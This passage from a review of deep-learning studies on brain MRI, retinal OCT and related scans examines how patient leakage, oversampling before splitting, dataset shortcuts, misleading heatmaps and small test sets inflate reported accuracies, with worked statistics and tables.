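Other reviews found the same weakness. *Predictive Modelling of Brain Disorders with Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (O'Connell, Cannon and Ó Broin, 2022) reviewed 60 studies, 24 of which used two-dimensional slices. Of those 24, 15 split their data by slice or may have done so. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) reported that about 31 per cent of the studies it covered used slices or patches, and that few of those with convolutional networks described a patient-level split.

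Leakage does not explain every implausible score. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes a failed attempt to repeat a study that had reported accuracies as high as 99.99 per cent on functional MRI, which records changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Splitting the data by slice instead of by person brought the replication much closer to those results, but its median accuracy was still only 84.1 per cent.

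A patient-level split does not by itself make a high score trustworthy. *Neuro-Duo-MIL* (Islam, Sumayya and colleagues, 2026) kept each person on one side of the split and reported 94.49 per cent on a three-way task, with 127 people in the test set. Its network also received memory test scores and dementia ratings, so the result has the same weakness that led Nicolae and Mocanu to discount their own gain.

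### Altered copies made before the split

Many datasets have too few images of the rarer classes, so developers add more. They may flip or rotate existing images (augmentation) or produce extra images of the rare classes (oversampling). Both are harmless if developers first set the test images aside and then alter only the training images. If they add images before separating the test set, an altered copy of a test image can end up in the training set.

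A popular oversampling method, SMOTE, mixes two real images. It takes an image *x* and a similar image *y* from the same class and creates

new image = *x* + λ(*y* − *x*)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a pixel has the value 100 in *x* and 120 in *y*, and λ is 0.25, the new pixel has the value 105. With a small λ, the new image is almost a copy of *x*.

This matters for a four-class Alzheimer's collection on Kaggle that many papers use. It has 6,400 slices: 3,200 without dementia, 2,240 with very mild dementia, 896 with mild dementia and only 64 with moderate dementia. For ADD-Net, a widely cited network, the collection was oversampled to 12,800 images before it was divided for training and testing. The network's reported accuracy was 98.63 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent without oversampling.

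If all four classes ended up equal, the rarest, moderate dementia, grew from 64 images to about 3,200, so about 98 per cent of its images were synthetic. If each real image could be blended with three others, there were at most 192 pairs, and each would have supplied an average of 16 or more blends. A random split would have scattered blends of the same pair across the training and test sets.

Adeyemi (2026), in *ADD-Net+*, repeated the procedure in both orders with a network of the same general design. Accuracy was 64.01 per cent with oversampling before the split and 55.73 per cent with oversampling of only the training images afterwards. The gap of about 8 points is consistent with leakage but does not show how much leakage contributed, because the test sets differed. Always giving the same answer would score about 25 per cent on the first test set, which had roughly equal classes, while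 always answering "no dementia" would score 50 per cent on the second, which kept the original mix.

Adeyemi could not reproduce ADD-Net's reported accuracy of 98.63 per cent and attributes the difference mainly to training details missing from the original paper. Oversampling in the wrong order is therefore a proven flaw in ADD-Net's method, but how much it contributed to that accuracy is unknown. In Adeyemi's tests, changes to the training procedure had a much larger effect, raising accuracy from 55.62 to 89.69 per cent on the stricter split.

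Even that split was by slice, because the collection has no patient numbers. In *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (2026) compared its training and test slices after shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They found that 874 of 960 test slices (91.0 per cent) had a training slice with a similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. This probably overstates the number of closely related slices, because the measure does not subtract each image's average brightness. Any two brains on a dark background therefore score highly, and every test slice had a match above 0.95. The team still treats its own accuracy of 95.94 per cent as an upper bound.

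The Kaggle collection very probably consists of 32 slices from each of 200 OASIS participants. Its class sizes of 3,200, 2,240, 896 and 64 are 32 times 100, 70, 28 and 2. According to Sifat and colleagues, the OASIS-1 study has exactly 70 people with very mild dementia, 28 with mild dementia and 2 with moderate dementia.

If so, and with 70 per cent of the images used for training, each test slice has on average about 22 slices from the same person in the training set. All 64 images of moderate dementia would come from two people. Adeyemi's final network classified all ten moderate test images correctly, but it may only have recognised two brains from its training images. Deenadayalan and colleagues also tested their network on OASIS scans as an independent check, but the check would not be independent if the training images also came from OASIS. Yagis and colleagues reached 66 to 69 per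 cent accuracy with 200 OASIS participants on the easier question of dementia or no dementia. This is a more realistic guide than 90 or 96 per cent on four classes.

### Brain tumours: a smaller gap

Li and Oluwadare made the same comparison for brain tumours, using the patient identifiers in the Figshare collection. They trained four pretrained networks on its 3,064 slices with five-part cross-validation. One version kept each patient's slices in a single part. The other assigned slices individually, with the same number of images and the same mix of tumours in each part, so 224 of the 233 patients had slices in more than one part.

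| Network | Patient-level balanced accuracy (per cent) | Slice-level balanced accuracy (per cent) | Difference in points (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9 | 98.2 | 4.3 (2.4 to 6.7) |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5 | 97.1 | 4.6 (2.8 to 6.9) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5 | 96.7 | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.3) |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6 | 97.7 | 3.2 (1.4 to 5.3) |

The gap stayed between 3.1 and 4.7 points in repeat experiments on two of the networks, with new random splits and training runs.

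A four-point drop is large for networks that make so few errors. ResNet50 misclassified 164 slices under the patient-level split but only 45 under the slice-level split, nearly three-quarters fewer. The slice-level split also made calibration look better than it was. The average gap between ResNet50's confidence and its actual accuracy was 3.2 points on unseen patients and 0.3 points with the slice-level split. A developer who saw only the second figure would conclude that the network's probabilities needed no correction.

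Some patient numbers differ only in their final letter and could belong to the same person, although the collection's author advised treating them as separate people. If they do belong to the same person, the patient-level split also leaks a little between training and test data. After Li and Oluwadare excluded the 734 slices this would affect, ResNet50's gap was 5.0 points. All of these slices showed gliomas, so removing them also changed the mix of tumours.

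Changing the split also changes which images the network trains on, so the comparison does not prove that recognising patients caused the gap. Li and Oluwadare ran a second experiment with fixed test images, adding to the training set either other slices from the test patients or the same number of slices, with the same tumour types, from other patients. Across two networks and two sets of test images, balanced accuracy was 0.2 to 5.9 points higher with the test patients' own slices than with those from other patients. Only one of the four differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the benefit did not grow steadily as they exposed the network to more of the test patients.

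Even a clear result would not have separated the effect of the patient's identity from other effects, because two slices from one patient usually share a scanner, its settings and the position of the tumour, and any of these could help a network. When the researchers hid only the tumour, the networks still reached about 80 to 93 per cent balanced accuracy. This result is hard to interpret because the networks had not been trained on masked images, but it is consistent with useful clues outside the tumour.

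Duong and colleagues found more direct evidence in the Nickparvar collection by training the same networks twice, once with linked images (copies or images from the same patient) on both sides of the split and once with them kept together. Their fine-tuned networks lost 3.3 to 3.6 points overall under the stricter split. The loss was 3.5 to 4.6 points on images that shared only a patient with the training set, about the same as the 3.7 to 4.0 points on images with a copy in it. On the 750 images with no known link, the change was small and not statistically significant, so the loss was concentrated in the images where leakage could have helped.

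In an earlier version of their paper, Duong and colleagues estimated the inflation at under half a point by comparing copied and uncopied test images, as the audit by Vangala and colleagues did. Duong and colleagues now say that estimate was wrong because the two groups of images came from different sources and the search for copies was incomplete.

Of the images in the Nickparvar test folder that can be traced to Figshare, 95.5 per cent came from patients who also had slices in the training folder, according to a figure from Vangala and colleagues quoted by Li and Oluwadare. This agrees with Asare's count. For these images, the official split therefore works almost like a random split by slice.

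### Retinal scans, and why the gap varies

The most widely used collection of retinal OCT images, Kermany's, had a similar fault. It covers three diseases of the macula and healthy eyes, and comes divided into training and test folders. Tampu and colleagues compared the patient numbers in the file names and found that 92 per cent of the 968 test images in version 2 came from patients who also had images in the training folder. Version 3 has no such overlap. Papers that used the version 2 folders reported accuracies of 95 to 99 per cent.

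Tampu and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers on several collections. On version 2 of Kermany's images, it scored 91.1 per cent with the supplied folders and 66.9 per cent with a patient-level split. On the smaller Srinivasan collection (3,231 images from 45 people), it scored 89.9 per cent with a slice-level split and 60.3 per cent with a patient-level split. On OCT images of breast tissue, where the network only had to tell cancer from normal tissue, the corresponding figures were 97.8 and 93.5 per cent.

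These results date from 2022 and may not hold for stronger networks. On the version 3 folders, which share no patients, the small network scored 70.4 per cent, while published papers report 96 to 99 per cent. One of those papers used the same network, and Tampu and colleagues could not explain the difference. The 2024 review *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle* repeats the warning against splitting OCT volumes by image, without adding new measurements.

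Slice-level splits thus added about 30 points for the Srinivasan images and about 4 for breast tissue. Tampu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the task explains much of the difference, and simple arithmetic supports them. Recognising a patient can only help on images that the network would otherwise get wrong. If *h* is the patient-level accuracy and recognition corrects a share *r* of the remaining errors, then

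slice-level accuracy = *h* + *r*(1 − *h*)

For breast tissue, the patient-level error rate was 6.5 per cent and the leak raised accuracy by 4.3 points, so *r*, the share of errors the leak removed, is about 0.66. For the Srinivasan images, the error rate was 39.7 per cent and the gain was 29.6 points, so *r* is about 0.75. The shares are similar, and the gain was larger for the Srinivasan images mainly because that task was harder, with an error rate about six times as high.

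The same calculation works for the other experiments.

| Task and source | Patient-level accuracy (per cent) | Slice-level accuracy (per cent) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, 200 people (Yagis and colleagues, ResNet-18) | 48.1 | 96.1 | 48.1 | 93 |
| Alzheimer's, OASIS, 200 people (Yagis and colleagues, VGG16) | 66.0 | 94.2 | 28.2 | 83 |
| Retina, Srinivasan (Tampu and colleagues) | 60.3 | 89.9 | 29.6 | 75 |
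| Brain tumours, Figshare (Li and Oluwadare, ResNet50, balanced accuracy) | 93.9 | 98.2 | 4.3 | 70 |
| Breast tissue (Tampu and colleagues) | 93.5 | 97.8 | 4.3 | 66 |
| Retina, Kermany version 3 (Tampu and colleagues) | 67.1 | 73.8 | 6.7 | 20 |

The drop in accuracy therefore varies too much to correct a published score by subtracting a fixed number of points. A tumour classifier that scores 98 per cent on a slice-level split may lose only 4 points on new patients, while an Alzheimer's classifier with the same score may lose 30. A classifier for a disease that the scans do not show may do no better than chance.

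The Kermany result does not fit the pattern, since the leak removed only a fifth of the errors even though there were many to remove. This is most likely because the Kermany collection has many more people. It has 5,319 people with about 20 images each, while the Srinivasan collection has 45 people with about 72 each. A network with only two convolutional layers may be able to learn the individual features of 45 people's eyes, but probably not those of several thousand. Yagis and colleagues similarly found that a slice-level split inflated accuracy most in their smallest samples.

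## Can a classifier score well without recognising the disease?

Even when the test set shares no images or patients with the training set, a network can score well by using a shortcut, without recognising the disease. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to subtle cues. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that identified photographs of horses by their watermark.

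### When each class has its own source

Training reduces a classifier's error using any feature that helps, whether that feature is a sign of disease or an accident of how the images were collected. Vangala and colleagues cite studies of chest X-rays in which networks for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 relied partly on traces of the hospital or equipment that produced the image.

The same can happen with the Nickparvar collection, where the classes come from different sources. Asare traced 1,229 of the 1,416 no-tumour images in the training folder and 391 of the 400 in the test folder to Br35H. The tumour images come mainly from Figshare or from sources he could not identify.

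Asare's counts allow an estimate of how accurate a program could be if it recognised only the source of each image. Suppose it labelled every image from Br35H as healthy and every other image as a tumour. On the test folder, it would correctly label 391 of the 400 healthy images and 1,104 of the 1,200 tumour images, since only 96 of the tumour images match Br35H. Its balanced accuracy would be 94.9 per cent, although it would not use any feature of the disease. The figure is approximate because Asare matched images to sources by perceptual hash.

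The pixels may contain traces of an image's source, such as typical brightness, the width of the black border or the blur left by resizing, even though the network is not given the source's name. Neither removing duplicates nor splitting the data by patient removes these traces.

Choosing which slices to include can also create a shortcut. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified tumour type with high accuracy using no information about the tumour itself. They suggest this was possible because of how radiologists picked the slices. A slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour, for example, will usually pass through the base of the brain, so its position alone is a strong hint of the tumour type.

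### Predicting a tumour from the file

Vangala and colleagues measured the link between source and diagnosis with a classifier that did not use the pictures themselves. They gave it each image's dimensions and shape, file size, number of bytes per pixel, colour format and JPEG quantisation tables, which control how strongly the file is compressed. The classifier was a gradient-boosted tree, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained it on the Nickparvar training folder and tested it on the test folder.

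| Classifier | Balanced accuracy, tumour or no tumour (per cent) |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, the best network | 98.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.7 |
| File properties and overall brightness | 96.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 96.5 |
| File properties only | 95.9 |
| Small network built from scratch | 83.0 |

The file properties did about as well as two widely used pretrained networks. A published accuracy of 96 per cent on this collection is therefore no evidence that a network can detect tumours.

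The result does not show that the networks took this shortcut. Software decodes each file and resizes the picture to a fixed grid before the network receives it, so the network has no access to file size or compression tables. Vangala and colleagues describe the score as an upper limit on the information available from the source, but the test does not guarantee this. Pixels may contain clues to the source that file properties lack, and adding a few measures of overall brightness already raised the score.

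File properties were much less useful for telling the four classes apart. They gave 65.2 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 95.0 per cent for the best network. Adding brightness raised the figure to 83.0 per cent, but some of that gain may come from real evidence of disease, since a large bright tumour changes a slice's average brightness. The source is therefore a strong clue to whether there is a tumour, but a weaker clue to its type.

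The team ran the same test on a collection of children's chest X-rays. File properties separated the two classes with 99.2 per cent balanced accuracy in cross-validation on the training images, but with only 49.6 per cent on the official test folder, which is no better than guessing. A developer who tested only on held-out training images would not have noticed the shortcut. In the brain collection the same shortcut works in both folders, so testing on the official test folder cannot reveal it either.

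### Hiding the brain or the background

Asare tested the networks by covering parts of the test images. He marked out the brain in each image automatically, by keeping the largest bright region and filling its holes. He then blacked out either everything outside that region or everything inside it. He also trained simple classifiers (logistic regressions) on the output of pretrained networks that he had not adapted to brain scans. These networks turn an image into a list of numbers, and the classifier learns a weight for each number.

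| Accuracy on four classes (per cent) | Full image | Brain only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks fine-tuned on full images (nine training runs) | 94.2 to 95.9 | 93.2 to 94.6 | 25.8 to 40.3 |
| Simple classifiers on frozen features (three networks) | 91.5 to 93.8 | 90.8 to 94.4 | 84.1 to 88.5 |

The fine-tuned networks lost only 0.4 to 1.3 points of accuracy when the background was removed, but fell towards the 25 per cent expected from guessing when the brain was removed. This is good evidence that they did not depend on the border of the image. It also weakens one argument in the audit by Vangala and colleagues, who took the 28 per cent of influence from outside the brain as a sign that the networks were picking up traces of the source.

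The simple classifiers show that the background nevertheless contains most of the information needed to name the class. The two results are compatible because the classifiers were trained on different images. Asare trained the simple classifiers on background-only images, so they had to rely on the background. The fine-tuned networks were trained on full images and first encountered blacked-out brains in the test. Part of their collapse may be due to the unfamiliar images, so the test cannot show exactly how much they used the background.

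Some of the information in the background may also be anatomical. Blacking out the brain leaves a brain-shaped hole, which still shows the direction of the slice and roughly how high in the head it lies. That could help a classifier guess the tumour type, as with the slices in Wallis and Buvat's experiments.

The brain-only test is limited mainly because clues to an image's source can lie inside the brain. Scanner noise, contrast and sharpness affect the whole picture, so covering the border does not remove them. The mask may often include the skull and scalp as well. Asare tested whether his fine-tuned networks had kept such clues by using their internal features to predict whether a tumour image came from Figshare or SARTAJ. The predictions were right for 82.3 to 86.4 per cent of 860 images, compared with 71.4 per cent for always choosing the more common source. The networks had therefore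 kept some information about the source, but this does not prove that they used it for the diagnosis.

His accuracy figures for each source allow a more direct check. A network that had learned that images from Br35H are healthy should do badly on the few tumours from that source. EfficientNetV2-M classified all 400 healthy test images correctly, so its 38 errors on Br35H images must all have been on the 96 tumours. It therefore misclassified 40 per cent of the Br35H tumours, compared with less than 1 per cent of those from Figshare and unidentified sources.

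Reliance on the source plausibly explains some of the 38 errors but cannot explain all of them. A network that relied on the source would call the Br35H tumours healthy, but Asare's published scores imply that EfficientNetV2-M called only about 23 tumour images healthy across all sources. At least 15 of the 38 errors must therefore be confusions between tumour types. Wrong labels or wrong source matches could explain these, and perhaps some of the others.

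### Alzheimer's disease and the edge of the brain

In Alzheimer's research, a shortcut can come from the software that prepares the scans. Most studies first remove the skull, scalp and neck from each image, a step called skull-stripping, so that the network focuses on the brain. *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022), an earlier paper from Tinauer's group, warned that this creates a new sharp edge in the image. A network may learn from that edge, and the cut may differ between patients and healthy people.

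Tinauer and colleagues tested this on 990 ADNI scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people. They matched the groups by age and sex, used scans made with a consistent protocol, and split the data by person. They trained the same small three-dimensional network on eight versions of the data, up to 30 times on each, with different splits and starting weights. Half of the versions had the skull removed. In some versions, they turned every point black or white depending on whether its brightness exceeded a threshold, which erases the contrast between grey and white matter and leaves only shapes.

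| Average accuracy (per cent) | Skull kept | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal grey scan | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7 | 79.6 |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0 | 81.6 |

Removing the skull raised the score on normal scans by about 10 points, and then erasing the contrast between grey and white matter barely lowered it. The network was therefore using the shape of the brain more than its texture. The team mapped which parts of the scan had influenced the answers and found that most were along the edge of the brain. They conclude that removing the skull had introduced a shortcut.

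The experiment gives stronger evidence for the finding about shape than for calling it a "shortcut". Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline and the size of its fluid-filled spaces are partly real signs of the disease. The high-threshold images with the skull still in place also gave 78.0 per cent, so a network could find most of the useful shape information without the edge left by removing the skull. The team had also tuned the network's size on skull-stripped scans, which may have put the other versions at a disadvantage.

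*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* reports a similar gain but interprets it in the opposite way. Skull-stripping raised the accuracy of its MRI classifier from 78.2 to 82.0 per cent, which the paper attributes to the removal of irrelevant features. Both interpretations predict a gain, so accuracy alone cannot show which is right. A better test would be to strip the same scans with several programs and by hand. A network that had learned the shape of the brain should give nearly the same answers each time, unlike one that had learned how a particular program strips scans.

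Brain shape is more clearly a shortcut when the classes come from different databases. *An unexpected confounder* found that networks used brain shape to classify such scans even where it should have had no clinical meaning. The effect disappeared when the researchers warped every brain to the same outline before training. Tinauer and colleagues also warped their scans to a standard brain, but their network still relied on the brain's edge. They point out that warping does not fully remove the shrinkage caused by the disease.

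### Age, sex, scanner and camera

A confounder is a property that is correlated with the diagnosis in a dataset and also affects the image. Age is the most obvious one in dementia research, because healthy ageing shrinks the brain, as dementia does. If the patients in a dataset are older than the healthy volunteers, a network can score well by estimating age.

*A confounder controlled machine learning approach* examined whether classifiers can score well without recognising the disease, using functional MRI scans of Alzheimer's patients from ADNI and much younger schizophrenia patients from another study. The researchers swapped the healthy comparison groups, so that they compared Alzheimer's patients with healthy people from the schizophrenia study. The results changed, and they concluded that differences in age and recruiting site had biased the classifiers.

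The cues can be invisible to a doctor. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained two types of network to predict sex and race from brain scans with the skull removed, using three datasets. They scored the networks by F1, which combines the share of a group's members that the network identifies with the share of its predictions for that group that are correct. F1 was 0.87 to 0.94 for sex. For race, it was 0.97 to 0.99 for White participants and 0.77 to 0.93 for Black participants, who were far fewer.

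Achara and colleagues then tested whether a network would use this information for diagnosis. From ADNI they built training sets in which one sex supplied most of the Alzheimer's cases and the other most of the healthy ones, and test sets with the pattern reversed. These networks performed clearly worse than networks trained on the ordinary mix, especially on people with Alzheimer's disease. A similar experiment with race gave a smaller drop, but ADNI had too few Black participants to create an equally strong imbalance. Because the researchers created these imbalances deliberately, the results show that networks will use sex as a shortcut when it is associated with diagnosis in the training data, but not how often this happens in ordinary studies.

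Differences between scanners and hospitals give classifiers further cues. Tinauer and colleagues cite multi-centre studies in which the scanner's manufacturer, its settings and the preprocessing software systematically changed both the images and the classifier's behaviour. If researchers correct for these differences badly, some of the effect can remain.

Few studies adjust for confounders. Of the 44 Alzheimer's studies reviewed by Young and colleagues, 35 adjusted for none, one adjusted for some, and eight adjusted for the important ones, such as age, sex and scanner. Splitting the data by patient does not help, because scans of different older patients with the same scanner's noise still look much alike.

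Retinal photographs carry the same risk. Networks can estimate a person's age and sex from a fundus photograph, which eye specialists cannot reliably do. Cameras differ in colour, sharpness and field of view. Image quality can also be associated with disease, for example because cataracts blur the image and are more common in older people. Any of these can become a shortcut if a developer takes the diseased eyes from a hospital clinic and the healthy ones from a screening programme. Taking both from one programme with the same cameras removes the camera cue but not the others. The file-property test takes minutes and would also suit retinal collections.

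### Heatmaps as a defence

Many papers answer the worry about shortcuts with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the image that mattered most to the network. The most common method is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It uses the stack of small maps produced by a late convolutional layer, often 7 by 7 cells each, and has three steps:

1. For the class of interest, it calculates how much the network's score would rise if the value in each cell rose slightly.
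2. It averages these numbers over each map, which gives map *k* a weight *w*ₖ.
3. It adds up the maps, multiplied by their weights, and sets negative totals to zero.

The heat in any cell is therefore

heat = max(0, Σ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ)

where *A*ₖ is the value of map *k* in that cell. If two maps have the values 4 and 2 in a cell, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.25, the heat is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The software then stretches the small grid over the full image, which makes the result look smoother and more precise than it is. One cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 2 per cent of the picture.

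Asare compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with tumour outlines drawn by experts on 165 test images. The hottest point of the map fell inside the outline in 25.5 per cent of images for the best network, ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, and in only one image for DINOv2-L. A random point would fall inside about 1.6 per cent of the time, because the tumour filled that share of the picture on average. The best network did far better than that, but its map still peaked outside the tumour in about three-quarters of images. The coarse grids of the heatmaps explain only part of these misses, since MedSigLIP-448 had a grid of 32 by 32 cells and its maps peaked inside the tumour in just 7.3 per cent of images.

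These misses could mean that the networks ignored the tumours or that the maps are poor guides to what the networks used. Asare's masking test suggests that the maps are poor guides for at least some networks. The Grad-CAM maps of DINOv2-L placed about 60 per cent of their heat outside the brain, yet blacking out everything outside the brain lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points, a drop that was not statistically significant. Another method covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. For the same network, its peak was inside the tumour in 11 of 40 images (27.5 per cent).

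The sample also limits the comparison. Only six of the 165 images were free of duplicates and shared patients, so the networks may have recognised many of the images without using the tumour. The networks' maps might look different for new patients.

Asare's maps changed almost completely when he replaced the trained weights in the deeper layers with random ones, so they depend on what the network has learned. But a map could pass this check and still mislead a doctor about the reason for a diagnosis.

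Other explanation methods have not solved the problem. Some, such as Grad-CAM, use the network's internal values, while "black-box" tools only change the input and record the output. *MRxaI* (2023) compared the two kinds on brain cancer scans and judged most black-box tools unsuitable for medical images. Asare tested LIME, a black-box tool, on 20 images per network, and the peak of its explanation fell inside the tumour in at most four images for any network.

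Even an accurate heatmap shows where a network found useful information, but not what that information was. Heat along the edge of a skull-stripped brain could reflect shrinkage or a trace left by the skull-stripping software. Achara and colleagues could not tell by eye whether their biased networks were using cues to sex or race, so they ranked the brain regions by heat and compared the rankings of different networks. Regions that gained importance in networks trained on sex-imbalanced data tended to be those used to predict sex, but this link held in only two of the four comparisons under a stricter statistical test.

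Researchers seldom check heatmaps against medical knowledge. Young and colleagues found eight Alzheimer's studies that used Grad-CAM, and only one compared the highlighted regions with the known pattern of the disease. Another eight used maps of a network's attention weights, and none made that comparison. Asare has prepared a test in which neuroradiologists would rate heatmaps without knowing which network produced them, but they have not yet rated any.

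## How much can a small test set show?

A measured accuracy depends partly on chance, because the test cases are only a sample of the patients a classifier might be used on. Testing on different patients from the same hospitals would give a slightly higher or lower figure, even without leakage or shortcuts. This variation grows as the test set shrinks, and is often larger than the differences papers report between networks.

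### The range around an accuracy

Suppose a classifier is right for a share *p* of all possible cases, and a developer tests it on *n* of them chosen at random. Score each case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

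standard error = √[ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ]

About 95 per cent of test sets give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The simplest 95 per cent confidence interval therefore extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured accuracy. Across many test sets, about 95 per cent of such intervals should contain the true accuracy.

For 98 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is 1.4 points and the interval runs from 95.3 to 100.7 per cent, although accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. The formula uses the measured accuracy in place of the unknown *p*, which makes the standard error too small near 100 per cent. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating a standard error for each possible value of *p* and including the values that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy. The lower limit is 93.0 per cent, where the standard error is 2.55 points and the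 measured accuracy is 1.96 standard errors higher. The upper limit is 99.4 per cent, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 7 per cent.

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared methods for calculating confidence intervals on 12 classification tasks, some of them with fundus photographs. They drew thousands of artificial test sets from the outputs of trained models and counted how often each interval contained the known true value. With only 10 cases, the Wilson interval contained it close to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 88 and 91 per cent for two common methods. Above about 25 cases, the choice of method mattered little for accuracy. A typical classification task needed about 250 cases for an interval 10 points wide, and balanced accuracy needed about 1,000 for an interval 5 points wide.

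Even a model with a perfect score may make errors on new cases. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*) to the power of *n*. This chance is 5 per cent when *e* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

Holding out 30 per cent of the 253-image Navoneel collection of brain scans leaves 76 images for testing. Even if a model makes no errors on them, its true error rate could be about 4 per cent. *Understanding Deep Neural Network Predictions for Medical Imaging Applications* (2019) used ten-part cross-validation on this collection because it has so few images. Each part holds about 25 images, so one error changes that part's score by 4 percentage points.

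According to Asare, another study of the collection, by Younis and colleagues, reported 96 per cent accuracy for a small convolutional network, 98.5 per cent for VGG16 and 98.14 per cent for the two combined. The last two differ by 0.36 points, less than one image would account for if all 253 had been test images. Asare also notes that the 98.41 per cent other papers often quote from this study is the combined model's precision (the share of its tumour predictions that were right), not its accuracy.

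According to Vangala and colleagues, researchers often use the Navoneel dataset as an apparent external test. Even a perfect score on its 130 images that do not overlap with the Nickparvar dataset would be consistent with a true error rate of 2.3 per cent.

The Alzheimer's classifier by Islam and colleagues was right for 120 of 127 people, which gives a confidence interval for its accuracy of 89 to 97 per cent. Only 30 of those people had Alzheimer's disease, and it recognised 28 of them, so the interval for its sensitivity is much wider, 79 to 98 per cent.

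### Slices are not separate cases

These formulas assume that the test cases are independent. Slices from one patient are not, because a tumour that is hard to identify in one slice is often hard to identify in the next. A patient-level split keeps the test patients out of training, but it does not make their slices independent.

Let *m* be the number of slices per patient and *r* the correlation between the scores, right or wrong, of two slices from the same patient. The variance of a patient's total score contains *m* terms for the single slices and *m*(*m* − 1) terms for the pairs, and each pair adds *r* times as much as a single slice. The variance of the accuracy is therefore 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for independent cases, so the slices are worth only

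effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent cases. For the 3,064 Figshare slices, about 13 from each of 233 patients, an *r* of 0.5 gives an effective number of 3,064 divided by 7, or about 440. For an accuracy of 98 per cent, this widens the margin of error from 0.5 to 1.3 points on each side. If every patient's slices were all right or all wrong, *r* would be 1 and the effective number would be about 236, close to the number of patients.

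Researchers rarely know *r*, but they can avoid the formula by resampling patients, a method called the patient-cluster bootstrap. Li and Oluwadare used it for the Figshare collection in three steps:

1. They drew patients at random within each tumour type until they had as many as in the original data. The same patient could come up more than once, and others not at all.
2. They kept all the slices of every patient they had drawn, and recalculated the result.
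3. They repeated this 5,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95 per cent of the results.

For ResNet50, the interval for the gap between the slice-level and patient-level splits was 4.4 points wide. The reported error counts imply that treating all slices as independent would give an interval at most 1.8 points wide for plain accuracy. If clustering by patient explained the whole difference in width, *r* would be about 0.4. This is only a rough check, because the 4.4-point interval is for balanced accuracy. The bootstrap also covers only the choice of patients, not variation between training runs.

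Asare resampled single images instead, which gave an interval of 94.5 to 96.6 per cent for his best network. This interval is probably too narrow because the images are not all independent. When he grouped the 1,600 test images by known patient and verified duplicate, they formed only 1,210 groups, and most of the images have no patient number.

### The smallest class

A test set with many images can still include very few patients at one stage of a disease. Lincoln and Maswood (2025), in *XDementNET*, report 99.66 per cent accuracy on the four-class Kaggle Alzheimer's collection. They confirm that its slices come from 200 people, only two of whom had moderate dementia.

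*Deep learning based prediction of Alzheimer's disease from magnetic resonance images* (2021) reports that the collection comes split into 5,121 training images and 1,279 test images. The class totals in *AD-Lite Net* (2024) also add up to 5,121 and include 52 of the collection's 64 slices of moderate dementia, which leaves 12 for the test set. A network that misclassified all 12 would lose only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy but 25 points of balanced accuracy.

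A network that classified all 12 correctly could have a true sensitivity of 78 per cent, by the same reasoning as for the 76 brain images. For the ten moderate slices that Adeyemi's network classified correctly, the figure is 74 per cent. Both calculations treat the slices as independent, but the slices come from two people. A classifier that recognises two patients out of two could have a true sensitivity of 22 per cent, since its chance of recognising both would then be 0.22 times 0.22, or about 5 per cent.

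More slices would not help. The larger Kaggle version of the OASIS scans has 488 slices of moderate dementia, but Sifat and colleagues traced them to two people as well. A patient-level split would have to put one of them in the training set, so sensitivity for this stage would be measured on only one person.

### Comparing two networks

Two networks tested on the same images usually agree on most of them. Any difference in their accuracy comes from the images that only one of them classifies correctly. The McNemar test counts these images. Let *b* be the number that only the first network gets right and *c* the number that only the second gets right. If the networks are equally accurate, each of these images is equally likely to count towards *b* or *c*.

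On Asare's test set, EfficientNetV2-M was 95.56 per cent accurate and Swin-V2-S 94.50 per cent. The first network alone was right on 26 images and the second alone on 9. The chance of a split at least that uneven in 35 tosses, called the p-value, is 0.6 per cent. For larger counts, researchers often use an approximation:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here it gives 16² / 35, or 7.3. A value above 3.84 means a p-value below 5 per cent, the usual limit for calling a difference statistically significant.

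But six networks make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 5 per cent would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 per cent. Asare therefore applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 15, the next smallest by 14, and so on. Before the correction, three pairs had p-values below 5 per cent. The correction raised the smallest from 0.6 to 9 per cent, so no two networks differed significantly.

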